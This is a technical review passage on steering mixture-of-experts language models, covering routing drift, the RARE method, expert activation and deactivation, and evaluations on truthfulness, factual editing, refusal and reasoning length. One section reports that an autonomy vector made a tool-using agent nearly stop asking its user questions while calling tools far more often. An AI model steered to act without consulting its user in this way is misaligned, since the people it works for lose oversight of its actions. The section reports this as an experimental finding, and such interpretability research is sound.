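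Zhang and colleagues measured the drift in Mixtral as the cosine distance between the router logits with and without steering. It was about 0.001 in the early layers, 0.038 at layer 17 and 0.119 (an angle of about 28 degrees) at layer 27, and it stayed close to 0.1 up to the last layer. They added vectors at 20 of the 32 layers, so the increase reflects both new vectors and the effects of earlier ones. Adding a vector at a single layer and measuring the drift in later layers would separate the two. Cosine distance also doesn't show how many experts were replaced, because the logits can change a lot without altering the selection, and a very small change can swap two experts that were almost tied.

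### Evidence that drift weakens steering

The same study gives the clearest evidence that ordinary steering can fail in MoE models. Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 7.6 to 46.7 billion parameters, using the method from Zou and colleagues' *Representation Engineering*. This method takes the main direction of variation between contrasting examples as the steering vector. They built the vectors from 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested them on another 200, counting an answer as correct if the model gave the truthful option the highest likelihood.

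Average accuracy rose only from 41.0% to 42.2%. Phi-mini-MoE, the smallest model by total parameters, gained four points, more than half of the combined improvement. The other five models each gained at most one point, which is only two questions.

These results show that the method had little effect but don't explain why. The study did not test the method on dense models. The other methods in the truthfulness test averaged between 43.8% and 58.6%, but they estimated the direction differently and also removed its router-visible component, so either change could explain their gains.

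Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of routing more directly by running four steering methods on Mixtral twice, once with normal routing and once with clean routing, which keeps the routing decisions the model makes without a steering vector. The average success rate was 9.5% with normal routing and 51.8% with clean routing. Keeping the original experts removes the replacement effect but leaves the input effect and the vector itself in place. If the result is reliable, most of the failure in Mixtral came from routing drift rather than a bad choice of direction.

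The result is still a single average over four methods on one model, Mixtral, where a replacement can matter most because one expert can carry half of a layer's output. The 9.5% is also surprisingly low. Mixtral scored 12.0% without steering in the paper's main safety test, so if the comparison used the same test, ordinary steering did slightly worse than no steering.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a behaviour-changing prefix to coding and translation requests. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between routing with and without the prefix was about 0.01 for coding and 0.03 for translation, compared with 0.41 between coding and translation. They conclude that routing depends mostly on the subject of a request, and that the model can behave differently while routing tokens through nearly the same experts. Replacing experts would then be a side effect of steering rather than part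 of how it works.

The comparison exaggerates the contrast because some of the gap between 0.03 and 0.41 comes from vocabulary. Routing depends partly on the token itself, and coding and translation requests contain different words. The prefix left the words of each request unchanged, and the measurement covered only those words.

### Evidence that steering works anyway

Marbut and colleagues concluded the opposite, that MoE routing does not hinder steering. They studied OLMoE and two of Zhang and colleagues' six models, GPT-OSS-20B and Mixtral. Both papers tested refusal, on which ordinary steering had a modest average effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but a much larger one in each of Marbut and colleagues' three models. In those three models, vectors taken from the experts' outputs alone usually had a weaker effect on refusal than ordinary steering did.

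The expert-based vectors have a weaker effect, which suggests that part of the useful direction comes from attention and earlier layers and bypasses the experts at the steered layer. That part can influence later layers regardless of which experts run.

Marbut and colleagues infer from success rates that routing drift is harmless. They did not measure how much steering changed the routing, or repeat the steering with the routing held fixed. A high success rate could mean that few experts were replaced, that the replacements made no difference, or that the new experts helped. The results do show that routing drift doesn't always prevent steering, including in Mixtral, where Zhang and colleagues found that it usually did.

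The two studies differ in almost every choice a researcher makes when steering a model:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Marbut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Main direction of variation between contrasting examples | Difference in means |
| Layers | Many: their own method edits 20 of 32 in Mixtral and 20 of 24 in GPT-OSS-20B | One, chosen by a search |
| Tokens | The first five generated tokens, in the truthfulness test | Every token of the prompt and the answer |
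| Strength | The original method's recommended settings | The vector at its natural length |
| Scoring | A safety classifier, or the likelihood of fixed answers | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as judge |

Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The GPT-4o judge agreed with human raters on 85% of 750 sampled responses, and errors of that size are much smaller than the difference between the two studies' results on the models they share.

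The choice of layer probably matters more. Marbut and colleagues tested candidate vectors by their effect on the model's output and kept the best. Zhang and colleagues chose the layers where the average hidden states of the two sets of examples were least similar. A concept is easy to read in those layers, but intervening there does not always work.

Which tokens receive the vector may also matter. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Adding a vector only while the model read the prompt worked, but adding the same vector only while it generated its answer had no measurable effect. This could explain at most part of the weak truthfulness result, because Zhang and colleagues' own method used the same five tokens and did much better. Three quarters of the layers in the model Yap steered use a recurrent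 mechanism in place of ordinary attention, which may make the prompt unusually important.

The number of layers and the strength of the vector may also affect which experts replace the original ones. For a difference-in-means vector, the router's response is

Rv = mean(z over set A) − mean(z over set B)

because the router is linear. Adding v once, with α = 1, therefore shifts the average logits for texts in set B to the average logits for texts in set A. The experts that come in tend to be those the model normally uses for set A, so they have been trained on similar hidden states. This holds only on average, at the token position where the researcher computed the means, and it ignores attention and normalisation. But it suggests that a single vector of natural length causes a fairly harmless kind of drift.

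When researchers add a vector at each of 20 layers, the stream at layer 20 already carries the shift from the earlier layers, and another vector pushes it beyond the average for set A. The router logits may then be unlike those for any ordinary text, and the router may select experts that had little training on such hidden states. If this explanation is right, clean routing should help a lot when researchers steer at many layers and very little when they steer at one. Neither study ran that comparison, but this explanation seems the most plausible way to reconcile their results.

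### Steering harmless traits

Yap showed that steering can succeed in MoE models on traits unrelated to safety training. Yap tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as an agent in 50 scenarios, each with tools to search the web, run code, read and write files, and ask the user questions. Yap built vectors for five traits, including autonomy and eagerness to use tools. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on sparse-autoencoder features, then used the autoencoder's decoder to convert the probe's weights into a direction in the residual stream. Yap added the resulting vector at one layer, for every token.

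| Vector | α | Questions to the user per scenario | Other tool calls per scenario | Scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Autonomy | 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy | 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Tool use | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Tool use | 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| Tool use | 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |

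With the autonomy vector at α = 2, the model almost stopped asking questions and made seven times as many other tool calls. The increase was about one standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43). At α = 5, the model stopped calling tools.

Yap describes the response to the tool-use vector as a phase transition, because moderate strengths made the model more likely to call no tools and a higher strength made it less likely. Expert replacement could produce this pattern, but Yap did not measure routing. The average number of tool calls other than questions rose with each increase in strength, from 0.30 to 4.00, so the response is less erratic than "phase transition" suggests. Three strengths are also too few to locate a threshold.

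The vectors for persistence and risk-taking failed. The risk-taking probe predicted its trait as well as the tool-use probe did, at the same layer (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), yet its vector only suppressed tool calls. Yap interprets this as a direction that predicts a behaviour without causing it. The risk-taking vector may instead have caused more damaging routing drift than the tool-use vector did. Calculating Rv for both vectors would be an easy first check.

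Yap also argues that all five vectors act on one underlying disposition, to act independently or to defer to the user. Part of the evidence is that every vector raised the autonomy score. But that score counts a scenario as autonomous whenever the model asks no questions, so a model that has stopped calling tools gets the maximum score. The types of tool call are better evidence that the vectors had specific effects. Under the autonomy vector at α = 2, 48% of calls ran code, while under the tool-use vector at α = 3, 88% were web searches. Merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to produce such different patterns.

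The study has no dense model for comparison and no difference-in-means vector. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) would make the dense comparison easier because it provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of five dense Qwen models and two MoE models, including the one Yap steered.

Izawa and colleagues also tried persona vectors on an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Adding the vectors to the attention output, just before the router, clearly strengthened the personas at layers 27, 32 and 39. The best layer varied by persona, and coherence fell more at some layers than at others. In the two smaller dense models, nearly all the personas responded best at a single layer. This difference may not be due to the experts, because Gemma 3 12B, a dense model, also had several effective layers. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the relevant computation over more layers.

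Searching for a single best layer, or reusing the layer that worked in a smaller model, could therefore miss the layers that work for a particular trait. Some traits may also be hard to steer at any layer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested many writing styles on a Qwen model and a Llama model. In both, bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest styles to induce, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. So the small gain on TruthfulQA may be due to both the routing and the difficulty of steering truthfulness.

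## Steering while holding the routing fixed

If routing drift weakens a steering vector, one remedy is to steer without changing the routing, which Zhang and colleagues designed RARE (router-agnostic representation engineering) to do. RARE removes the part of the vector that affects the router, then corrects any drift that reappears in later layers. It raised average TruthfulQA accuracy across six models from 41.0% without steering to 58.6%, but it is unclear how much of this gain comes from keeping the original experts.

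### Whether new behaviour needs new experts

Holding the routing fixed would be a mistake if a model needed different experts to behave differently. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing how the router treats pairs of texts. Their measure is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two routing distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), with i running over all experts.

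The researchers averaged the divergence over tokens and layers. The paper's largest value, 0.707, is consistent with base-2 logarithms because it is above the maximum for natural logarithms. With two experts, moving from an even split to 60/40 gives a divergence of about 0.007, and moving from an even split to 90/10 gives about 0.15.

According to the appendix, the experiment with a behaviour-changing prefix gave divergences of 0.010 for coding and 0.035 for translation, but the main text lists the two figures in the opposite order. Coding and translation requests still differed by 0.338 when both had the prefix. The measurement covered only the request, so it doesn't show which experts run while the model responds.

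Another experiment did measure routing on responses. The researchers gave three models a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request and compared the routing on the two. As a control, they compared refusals of different requests. They also counted how many of each layer's eight most-used experts the two texts shared.

| Model | Divergence, same request | Divergence, different requests | Shared experts, same request | Shared experts, different requests |
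|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.043 | 0.247 | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.014 | 0.349 | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.005 | 0.031 | 7.84 | 5.79 |

This is better evidence because refusals of different requests often share stock phrases, while a refusal and a compliant answer use different words, so wording should have shifted the result in the opposite direction. But a divergence of 0.005 is surprisingly low for texts with different words at most positions. The two measures also give different results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the divergence was 26 times as high in the control but the number of shared experts was hardly lower.

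The researchers also rewrote harmful requests as benign ones with the same structure, so that a plan to ruin a city became a plan to build one. The divergence within these pairs was 0.101, compared with 0.236 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.228 for random pairs of benign ones. Changing a few words that express the purpose had more than 40% as much effect as changing the whole request. The router seems to respond to intent, or at least to the words that express it. Since Wang and colleagues could read reasoning behaviours from router logits about as well as from the residual stream, routing depends on more than the topic.

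These experiments support only the claim that a model can produce quite different responses with similar routing. None of them used a steering vector, so they don't show whether the routing drift from steering does any harm.

### The algorithm

RARE starts with two sets of contrasting texts and records the hidden state h at each router's input. For truthfulness, the researchers paired each TruthfulQA question with both the benchmark's best answer and an incorrect one. For factual editing, they made a separate vector for each fact. A language model wrote five versions of the question, and each was paired with both the original answer and the new one, giving ten texts per fact.

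The method then selects layers to steer, where the average hidden states of the two sets are least similar, and layers to protect, where the sets' router logits differ most. A layer can be in both groups. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method steers 30 of the 48 layers and protects 37. In Mixtral, it steers 20 layers and protects 22.

At each steered layer, an estimator turns the recorded hidden states into a vector v. RARE projects this vector onto the router's null space, the set of all vectors with no effect on the logits, and adds the result:

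h ← h + (I − P)v

Here I is the identity matrix and P is the projection onto the router-visible component, as in the split Ye and colleagues describe. For the earlier router with rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the vector (0.5, 1, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2). This removes slightly more than necessary, because (0.5, 0, 2) would raise both logits equally and leave the routing unchanged.

The projected vector can still shift the logits in later layers. To correct this, RARE also runs the model on the same tokens without steering. This is the clean pass, and h⁰ is its hidden state at a given layer. At each protected layer, RARE replaces the steered hidden state h′ with

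h̃ = Ph⁰ + (I − P)h′

The visible component now comes from the clean pass and the blind component from the steered pass. The router logits are therefore Rh⁰, the same as without steering, so the layer selects the same experts with the same gate weights.

Zhang and colleagues compared steered and clean router logits on Mixtral. In 12 of the last 16 layers, the cosine distance between them was below 0.00001, and the largest distance was 0.004. The equation forces the logits to match at protected layers, so a tiny distance there only confirms that the code works. The leading digits of the reported distances rise steadily with depth, from 2.7 to 5.4, while their orders of magnitude jump between about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻³. Measurements would not normally show this pattern, so the check needs repeating.

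### What the clean pass costs

The clean pass roughly doubles the computation for every steered token, and during generation each pass needs its own store of attention keys and values from earlier tokens. Storing the hidden states from the clean pass takes little extra memory, because the correction uses only their visible component. In Qwen3-30B-A3B this is 128 numbers per protected layer, or 4,736 per token. The two passes could run side by side, with the clean one slightly ahead. They use the same experts at protected layers, so the hardware could load those experts' weights once for both.

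After the first few steered tokens, the clean pass processes text that the unsteered model might never have written. It shows how the model would route that text without the steering vector, which may differ from how the model would have routed its own unsteered answer.

A simpler way to hold the routing fixed is to record the experts and gate weights from the clean pass and force the steered pass to use them. *Router Drift Control* (2026) describes a similar technique, routing replay, for reinforcement learning, where the model can select different experts for the same tokens during generation and training. Replay for steering also needs a clean pass, but it doesn't need a projection, so the experts receive the whole vector. This could matter because Ahrac and colleagues found that experts in OLMoE compute with the visible component too. Zhang and colleagues' clean-routing comparison on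 Mixtral is close to replay, but they did not repeat it for truthfulness or factual editing.

### Five ways to estimate the vector

Zhang and colleagues tried five estimators with the same projection and correction. The simplest is the difference in means, α(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average hidden states for the desired and undesired texts. Linear discriminant analysis adjusts this difference for how much the hidden states vary within each set:

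v = α(W + ρI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

W is the within-set covariance matrix, pooled over both sets, and ρ is a small positive constant that ensures the inverse exists. Suppose the difference in means is (1, 1) and the variances are 4 and 1. Ignoring ρ, the adjusted vector is (0.25, 1), so the noisier dimension counts for less. The adjusted direction maximises variation between the sets relative to variation within them. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, it matches the difference in means when both sets vary equally in all directions.

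The probe estimator uses the direction of a linear probe's weights. The low-rank estimator keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies along the main directions of variation across all the texts. The last estimator, AffineGaussian, stretches the mean difference along directions where the desired examples vary more than the undesired ones, shrinks it where they vary less, and then rescales it to its original length.

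AffineGaussian did best overall, but its theoretical basis is weak. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) shows that if two sets of hidden states have normal distributions with equal covariances, adding the difference between their means turns one set into the other with the least change. If their covariances differ, each hidden state needs a different shift. AffineGaussian instead adds the same vector to every hidden state, and this vector generally doesn't move one mean to the other even when α is 1. *Representation Surgery* (2024) finds that adding the mean difference is enough to match the two means with the least squared change, even if the distributions aren't normal.

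In factual editing, AffineGaussian also has very little data for estimating covariance. With five examples in each set, each estimated covariance matrix has nonzero variance in at most four directions. Outside a subspace of at most eight dimensions, the estimator only rescales the mean difference.

The researchers chose a strength α for each estimator from 26 values, using a validation set from their safety test. The best value was 3.5 for the difference in means and 1.75 for AffineGaussian. The two vectors have equal length before this scaling, so AffineGaussian performed better than the difference in means with a vector half as long. Its advantage must therefore come from the vector's direction rather than its length.

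### Truthfulness

The table gives averages over the six models, using the same TruthfulQA test and ordinary steering method as before. The last two columns come from CounterFact, a benchmark that tests changes to individual facts.

| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | New answer preferred for edited fact | Original answer preferred for neighbouring fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
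| Ordinary steering | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
| RARE, low-rank | 43.8% | 72.9% | 10.8% |
| RARE, difference in means | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| RARE, probe | 51.5% | 87.3% | 24.9% |
| RARE, discriminant analysis | 55.8% | 94.8% | 39.5% |
| RARE, AffineGaussian | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

AffineGaussian raised accuracy in every model, by 12.5 points in Phi-3.5-MoE and up to 23.5 in Phi-mini-MoE. A score on 200 questions has a margin of error of about seven points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Its advantage over discriminant analysis is less certain, because discriminant analysis did better on two of the six models.

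It is less clear that the models became more truthful. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. The benchmark's developers responded with a two-answer version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, in which the correct and incorrect answers are as similar in length and format as possible. *Judging by the Cover* reports that a logistic regression on six surface features, including word count and number of negations, can still tell true answers from false ones in that version.

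Zhang and colleagues took both their vectors and their test questions from the original version of the benchmark. A vector could therefore raise the score by favouring answers phrased like the benchmark's correct ones. Discriminant analysis picks out whatever separates the two sets most cleanly, which may well be phrasing. Ordinary steering used the same data and gained almost nothing, so the data alone doesn't explain RARE's result. Testing the vectors on a different set of true and false statements would show how much of the gain depends on truth rather than phrasing.

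### Factual editing

An edit in CounterFact might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit succeeds if the model then gives "Rome" a higher likelihood than "Paris" as the tower's location. A neighbouring prompt might ask where another Paris landmark is, and the model should still prefer "Paris".

With RARE and AffineGaussian, the model preferred the new answer for 96.3% of the edited facts, but also for about 77% of neighbouring facts, up from 15%. With the difference in means, it preferred the new answer more often for neighbouring facts (86%) than for the edited ones (80%). This suggests that both kinds of vector mostly promote the new answer regardless of the question.

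The way RARE builds the vector explains much of this. The paired texts for a fact differ only in the answer, so the mean difference mostly represents "Rome" minus "Paris", and RARE uses the same vector for every prompt. Discriminant analysis was the most selective estimator, scoring 95% on edited facts and about 61% on neighbours.

Changing the model's weights avoids most of the damage. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, using a separate projection for each expert. The method records each expert's neuron activations on prompts whose answers should stay the same, and allows only weight changes that have almost no effect on those activations. The expert's output for those prompts then hardly changes, and neither do the inputs to later routers.

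After 1,000 CounterFact edits, Gu and colleagues' method succeeded on 99.3% of edits in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 95.9% in GPT-OSS-20B, and scored 81% on unrelated controls in both, down from about 84.5% before editing. RARE succeeded on 99.0% and 90.0% of edits in models from the same two families, but preserved only 26.5% and 29.5% of neighbouring facts. The tests differ, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Unlike a fixed vector, which affects every prompt, a weight edit can affect some prompts and leave others alone.

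This method's success is only weak evidence that stable routing preserves facts. Removing the projection reduced the overlap between the experts selected before and after editing from 87–90% to about 73%. But the projection protects the chosen prompts directly as well as through the routing, and the comparison without it covers only routing. Stable routing may therefore be a by-product of the projection rather than the reason facts are preserved.

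### General ability

Zhang and colleagues also measured MMLU accuracy while steering the models for their safety test. Average accuracy was 77.8% without steering, 67.8% with RARE, 65.7% with ordinary steering and 64.5% with an expert-level steering method. They conclude that RARE has the best trade-off between control and general ability.

RARE's two-point lead over ordinary steering in average MMLU accuracy is weak evidence that it does less damage. Each score comes from 228 questions, four from each MMLU subject, so the margin of error is about six points per model. Ordinary steering also scored higher on four of the six models. RARE's average is higher because of the other two, where it scored 78.1% against 64.0% on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 81.1% against 62.7% on GPT-OSS-20B. The claim that RARE offers a better trade-off between changing behaviour and preserving accuracy is more defensible,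 since its vectors changed behaviour much more with a similar loss of accuracy.

The ten-point loss also shows that steering can reduce performance even when the routing is mostly preserved. RARE returns the router logits to their unsteered values at most layers, so expert replacement can't explain much of the loss. The rest must come from the vector's effect on what the original experts compute and on later layers.

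### How much the projection contributes

Separating the effect of the projection from that of the estimator requires testing the same vectors with and without the projection. For truthfulness and factual editing, Zhang and colleagues report every estimator with the projection but none without it. Ordinary steering can't serve as the missing comparison, because it uses a different estimator and Zhang and colleagues tuned the strengths only for RARE.

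The available comparisons suggest that the estimator matters more than the projection for truthfulness. RARE with the difference in means scored 46.5%, 4.3 points above ordinary steering. Replacing the difference in means with AffineGaussian, with the projection still in place, added another 12.1 points. The low-rank estimator is the most similar to ordinary steering, because both rely on the main directions of variation in the hidden states. With the projection it scored 43.8%, only 1.6 points above ordinary steering. However, a better estimator may have its full effect only when the routing is stable, so the gains from the estimator and the projection may not simply add up.

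In factual editing, the success rate rose from 28.8% with ordinary steering to 80.4% with the projected difference in means, and AffineGaussian added only 15.9 points. But the strength chosen for the difference in means was 3.5 times the vector's natural length, and RARE applied such a vector at 16 to 30 layers, depending on the model. A push that strong could promote the new answer with or without stable routing, and one would expect it to cause the collapse on neighbouring facts.

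An appendix reports an ablation on the safety test that compares the AffineGaussian estimator with and without RARE's projection and correction, using the same examples, layers and strength. Without them, the estimator did slightly worse on average than ordinary steering. With them, it was several times as effective on average and did better on all six models. This is the best evidence for RARE because both runs use the same estimator, so the estimator can't explain the difference.

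The ablation appears to use the steering strength that worked best with the projection, and the unprojected vector might have needed a different one. It also switches the projection and the later correction on together. The correction does more than preserve routing, since it resets up to 128 dimensions of the experts' input to their unsteered values at as many as 37 layers, which may repair hidden states that repeated steering has pushed too far. Replaying the clean routing without resetting anything would test whether the routing itself is responsible, and resetting a random subspace of the same size would test whether repair alone helps.

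### Drift that does no measurable harm

Research on merged models suggests that this kind of test is necessary. Merging combines the weights of several specialised versions of a model into one, and often changes which experts run. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied six merged models built from DeepSeekMoE, OLMoE and Qwen3-MoE, and found that 27% to 54% of expert selections differed from those of the specialised model. Most of these changes came from altered hidden states, as they do in steering, rather than from altered router weights.

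The researchers then forced each merged model to use the specialised model's routing on science questions. Accuracy changed by between −1.6 and +1.2 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The size of the drift also didn't predict how restoring the routing would affect the next token's likelihood (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52). One reason may be that different sets of experts can produce similar results. The new and original selections gave layer outputs with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98, although the individual experts that entered and left the selection produced almost unrelated outputs.

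Larger disruptions did cause harm that restoring the routing could repair. When Wang, Gu and colleagues shuffled the router logits in merged OLMoE models, replaying the original routing raised accuracy by 12.5 to 14.8 points with four layers shuffled and by 26.6 to 32.8 points with all 16 shuffled. Shuffling a single layer had no consistent effect. This fits the earlier suggestion that steering causes harmful drift when applied at many layers but fairly harmless drift when applied at one.

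## Steering by activating and deactivating experts

Expert-level steering changes which experts process the hidden state at a layer but leaves the hidden state itself alone, whereas RARE keeps the selected experts fixed and changes the hidden state they process. If a model uses some experts more when it shows a behaviour, running them more or less often may strengthen or weaken that behaviour.

### Choosing experts and editing their scores

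The usual procedure starts with two sets of texts that contrast in one respect, as for a difference-in-means vector. Instead of hidden states, the researcher records which experts the router selects for each token. The selection difference of expert i in a given layer is

Δᵢ = aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B

Here A and B are the numbers of tokens in the two sets, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of those tokens that the router sends to expert i. To promote the behaviour in the first set, the researcher activates the experts with the most positive differences, deactivates those with the most negative ones, or does both.

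*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) introduced this version of the method, called SteerMoE. It uses the difference in selection rates rather than their ratio because a rise from 1 selection to 50 is a 50-fold increase but may be noise. However, the difference favours experts that run often. An expert whose selection rate rises from 30% to 36% ranks above one whose rate rises from 0.1% to 4%, although the second is far more specific to the behaviour.

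During inference, the method converts a layer's router logits z to log-probabilities, s = log softmax(z), and overwrites the scores of the chosen experts:

sᵢ ← max(s) + ε to activate expert i

sᵢ ← min(s) − ε to deactivate expert i

The margin ε is small, for example 0.01. The layer then selects its top k experts and computes their gate weights as usual. Fayyaz and colleagues convert the logits to put all layers on a common scale, but the conversion only subtracts the same number from every logit in a layer, so applying these two rules to the raw logits would give the same result.

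In the earlier example with logits 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0, activating expert 4 raises its score just above expert 1's. The layer then runs experts 4 and 1 with gate weights of about 0.50 each, so expert 4, which did not run before, now supplies half the output. Deactivating expert 1 instead leaves experts 2 and 3, with gate weights of 0.52 and 0.48.

If a researcher activates more than k experts in a layer that selects k, they tie for the highest score and some still don't run, so Wang and colleagues keep only the k with the strongest association. With exactly k activated, the layer runs the same experts with equal weights on every token, regardless of the router's original scores. If a researcher deactivates so many experts that fewer than k others remain, the layer must still run some of the deactivated ones. Neither edit affects shared experts, which have no router score, so this method can't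 switch off a behaviour that depends mainly on a shared expert.

Fayyaz and colleagues describe the edit as soft because other experts still contribute. But an activated expert always has the highest gate weight or ties for it, so it supplies at least 1/k of the routed output when the weights sum to 1.

Activation also affects many more tokens than deactivation. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on one token in 16, so deactivating it changes which experts are selected for that token, while activating it changes the selection for the other 15. This probably explains why the model's fluency fell after fewer activations than deactivations in Fayyaz and colleagues' tests. They add that training for balanced load may give each expert similar experts that can replace it, which would make deactivation less harmful.

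### Faithfulness and safety

Fayyaz and colleagues steered six models toward two behaviours: answering from a supplied document and refusing harmful requests. The number of experts they edited varied a lot.

| Model | Experts in all layers | Activated for faithfulness | Deactivated for faithfulness | Activated for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,608 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 768 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
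| Mixtral | 256 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 512 | 10 | 75 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 0 | 500 | 15 |

The faithfulness edit covers about 2% of the experts in GPT-OSS-120B but 43% of those in Mixtral, so in Mixtral it is hard to describe as switching a few specialized experts on or off. The researchers argue that deactivating experts is generally better than activating them, but they used only activation to steer all six models toward safety.

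For faithfulness, the paired inputs came from SQuAD, a set of questions with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. One input had the passage followed by the question, and the other had only the question. The researchers counted expert selections on the question's tokens, which are identical in both inputs. This removes differences in wording, but in one input the question comes later, after several sentences of prose. Some of the chosen experts may respond to the question's position or the presence of preceding text rather than to reliance on the document. Pairing each question with an irrelevant passage would help separate these effects.

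The tests included documents with altered facts, documents without the answer and sets of documents that contradicted one another. A faithful model follows the document even when the document is wrong. Given a document that named Google as the developer of the iPod, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered "Apple" without steering and "Google" with it. Across five benchmarks, the largest gain in faithfulness for any one model on any one benchmark was 27%. Accuracy on MCTest, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, hardly changed.

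To find experts associated with safe responses, the researchers paired each harmful request with either a stock refusal or the harmful answer from the original dataset. They counted how often each expert was selected during the response, so the difference between the two cases partly reflects the vocabulary of refusals. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the word "Sorry" triggered 45 of the 50 experts most associated with safe responses, so activating these experts could simply make apologies more likely.

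If so, the steered models might be expected to refuse harmless requests too, but all of them complied with all 100 harmless requests in a test that uses alarming verbs (for example, "How to capture precious moments?"). On harmful requests, the share of responses that a safety classifier accepted rose by up to 20%.

Fayyaz and colleagues do not describe a separate development set for choosing how many experts to edit, so their best results may be somewhat optimistic. They also did not compare the chosen experts with random ones. Their checks on general ability covered reading comprehension, fluency and unnecessary refusals, but not mathematics or broad knowledge. These checks may have been too easy to show damage, because an expert-level method lowered MMLU accuracy by 13 points in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

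### Shortening a model's reasoning

Wang and colleagues used the same edit to make reasoning models stop sooner. These models often reach a correct answer early and then check it repeatedly. The researchers activated or deactivated the experts whose selection rates rose most during one of the six reasoning behaviours.

They tested four models on MATH500 and AIME 2026 (competition maths), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and AICrypto (cryptography). The table gives the change in generated tokens and, in brackets, the change in accuracy in percentage points.

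| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond | AICrypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | −32.2% (0.0) | −24.9% (+2.2) | −21.2% (−0.5) | −44.9% (+2.2) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −23.1% (+0.6) | −22.0% (+2.1) | −19.8% (−0.3) | −30.0% (+1.0) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −62.4% (+0.4) | −18.6% (0.0) | −23.9% (+1.5) | −63.3% (+0.5) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −33.3% (+1.1) | −30.9% (+3.3) | −37.6% (+0.5) | −56.0% (+0.5) |

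The median saving was 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. Each model attempted every AIME problem eight times, but the contest has only 30 problems a year, so the accuracy gains on it are less certain than the savings.

Wang and colleagues chose which experts to edit, and how many, on development problems separate from the test problems. For AIME, they had only 15 development problems from other contests. For AICrypto, they used the maths development set, so the large savings there did not depend on tuning to cryptography questions. All four benchmarks test reasoning with short, checkable answers, and the study did not test whether the same edits affect ordinary conversation or instruction following. Activating experts associated with a behaviour did not reliably improve accuracy, and they present the method as a way to save computation rather than to make models more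 capable.

In all 16 settings, steering also saved more tokens than a system prompt asking for concise reasoning. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because the researchers tuned the edits on development data but used one fixed prompt, which told the model to put accuracy before brevity. The prompt came close on MATH500 with GPT-OSS-120B, saving 30.3% of tokens compared with 33.3% for steering.

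### What the random control rules out

For each selected set of experts, Wang and colleagues also edited a random set of the same size in the same direction. The random edits lengthened the output in 14 of the 16 settings and often lowered accuracy. Disrupting the router by editing that many experts therefore doesn't usually shorten reasoning, and the reduction in length depends on the choice of experts.

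The random control sets were not matched to the tested sets for how often their experts run. At layer 12 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ten experts most associated with planning, reflection or conclusion received 15% to 23% of the routing weight, whereas ten random experts out of 128 would receive about 8%. Suppressing a planning set therefore probably displaces two or three times as much computation as suppressing a random set. This alone is unlikely to explain the result, since a larger disruption would have to reverse the effect of a smaller one. Still, random sets with the same selection rates in the same layers would make a better control.

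The selected sets were also the best of many candidates on the development problems, while the random sets had not gone through such a selection. A similar search among random sets might also find some that shorten reasoning. The reduction would still be real, because the test problems were new, but it might have little to do with the label "planning".

A comparison with other behaviours partly answers both objections. On 100 MATH500 problems, suppressing planning experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B shortened its output by 22%. Suppressing restatement experts lengthened it by 1%, reflection experts by 5% and execution experts by 52%. Every set that the researchers selected on development data also included planning experts to suppress. But the sets of experts differed in size between behaviours. In one worked example, the researchers suppressed 200 planning experts, 100 reflection experts and either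 30 or 100 execution experts.

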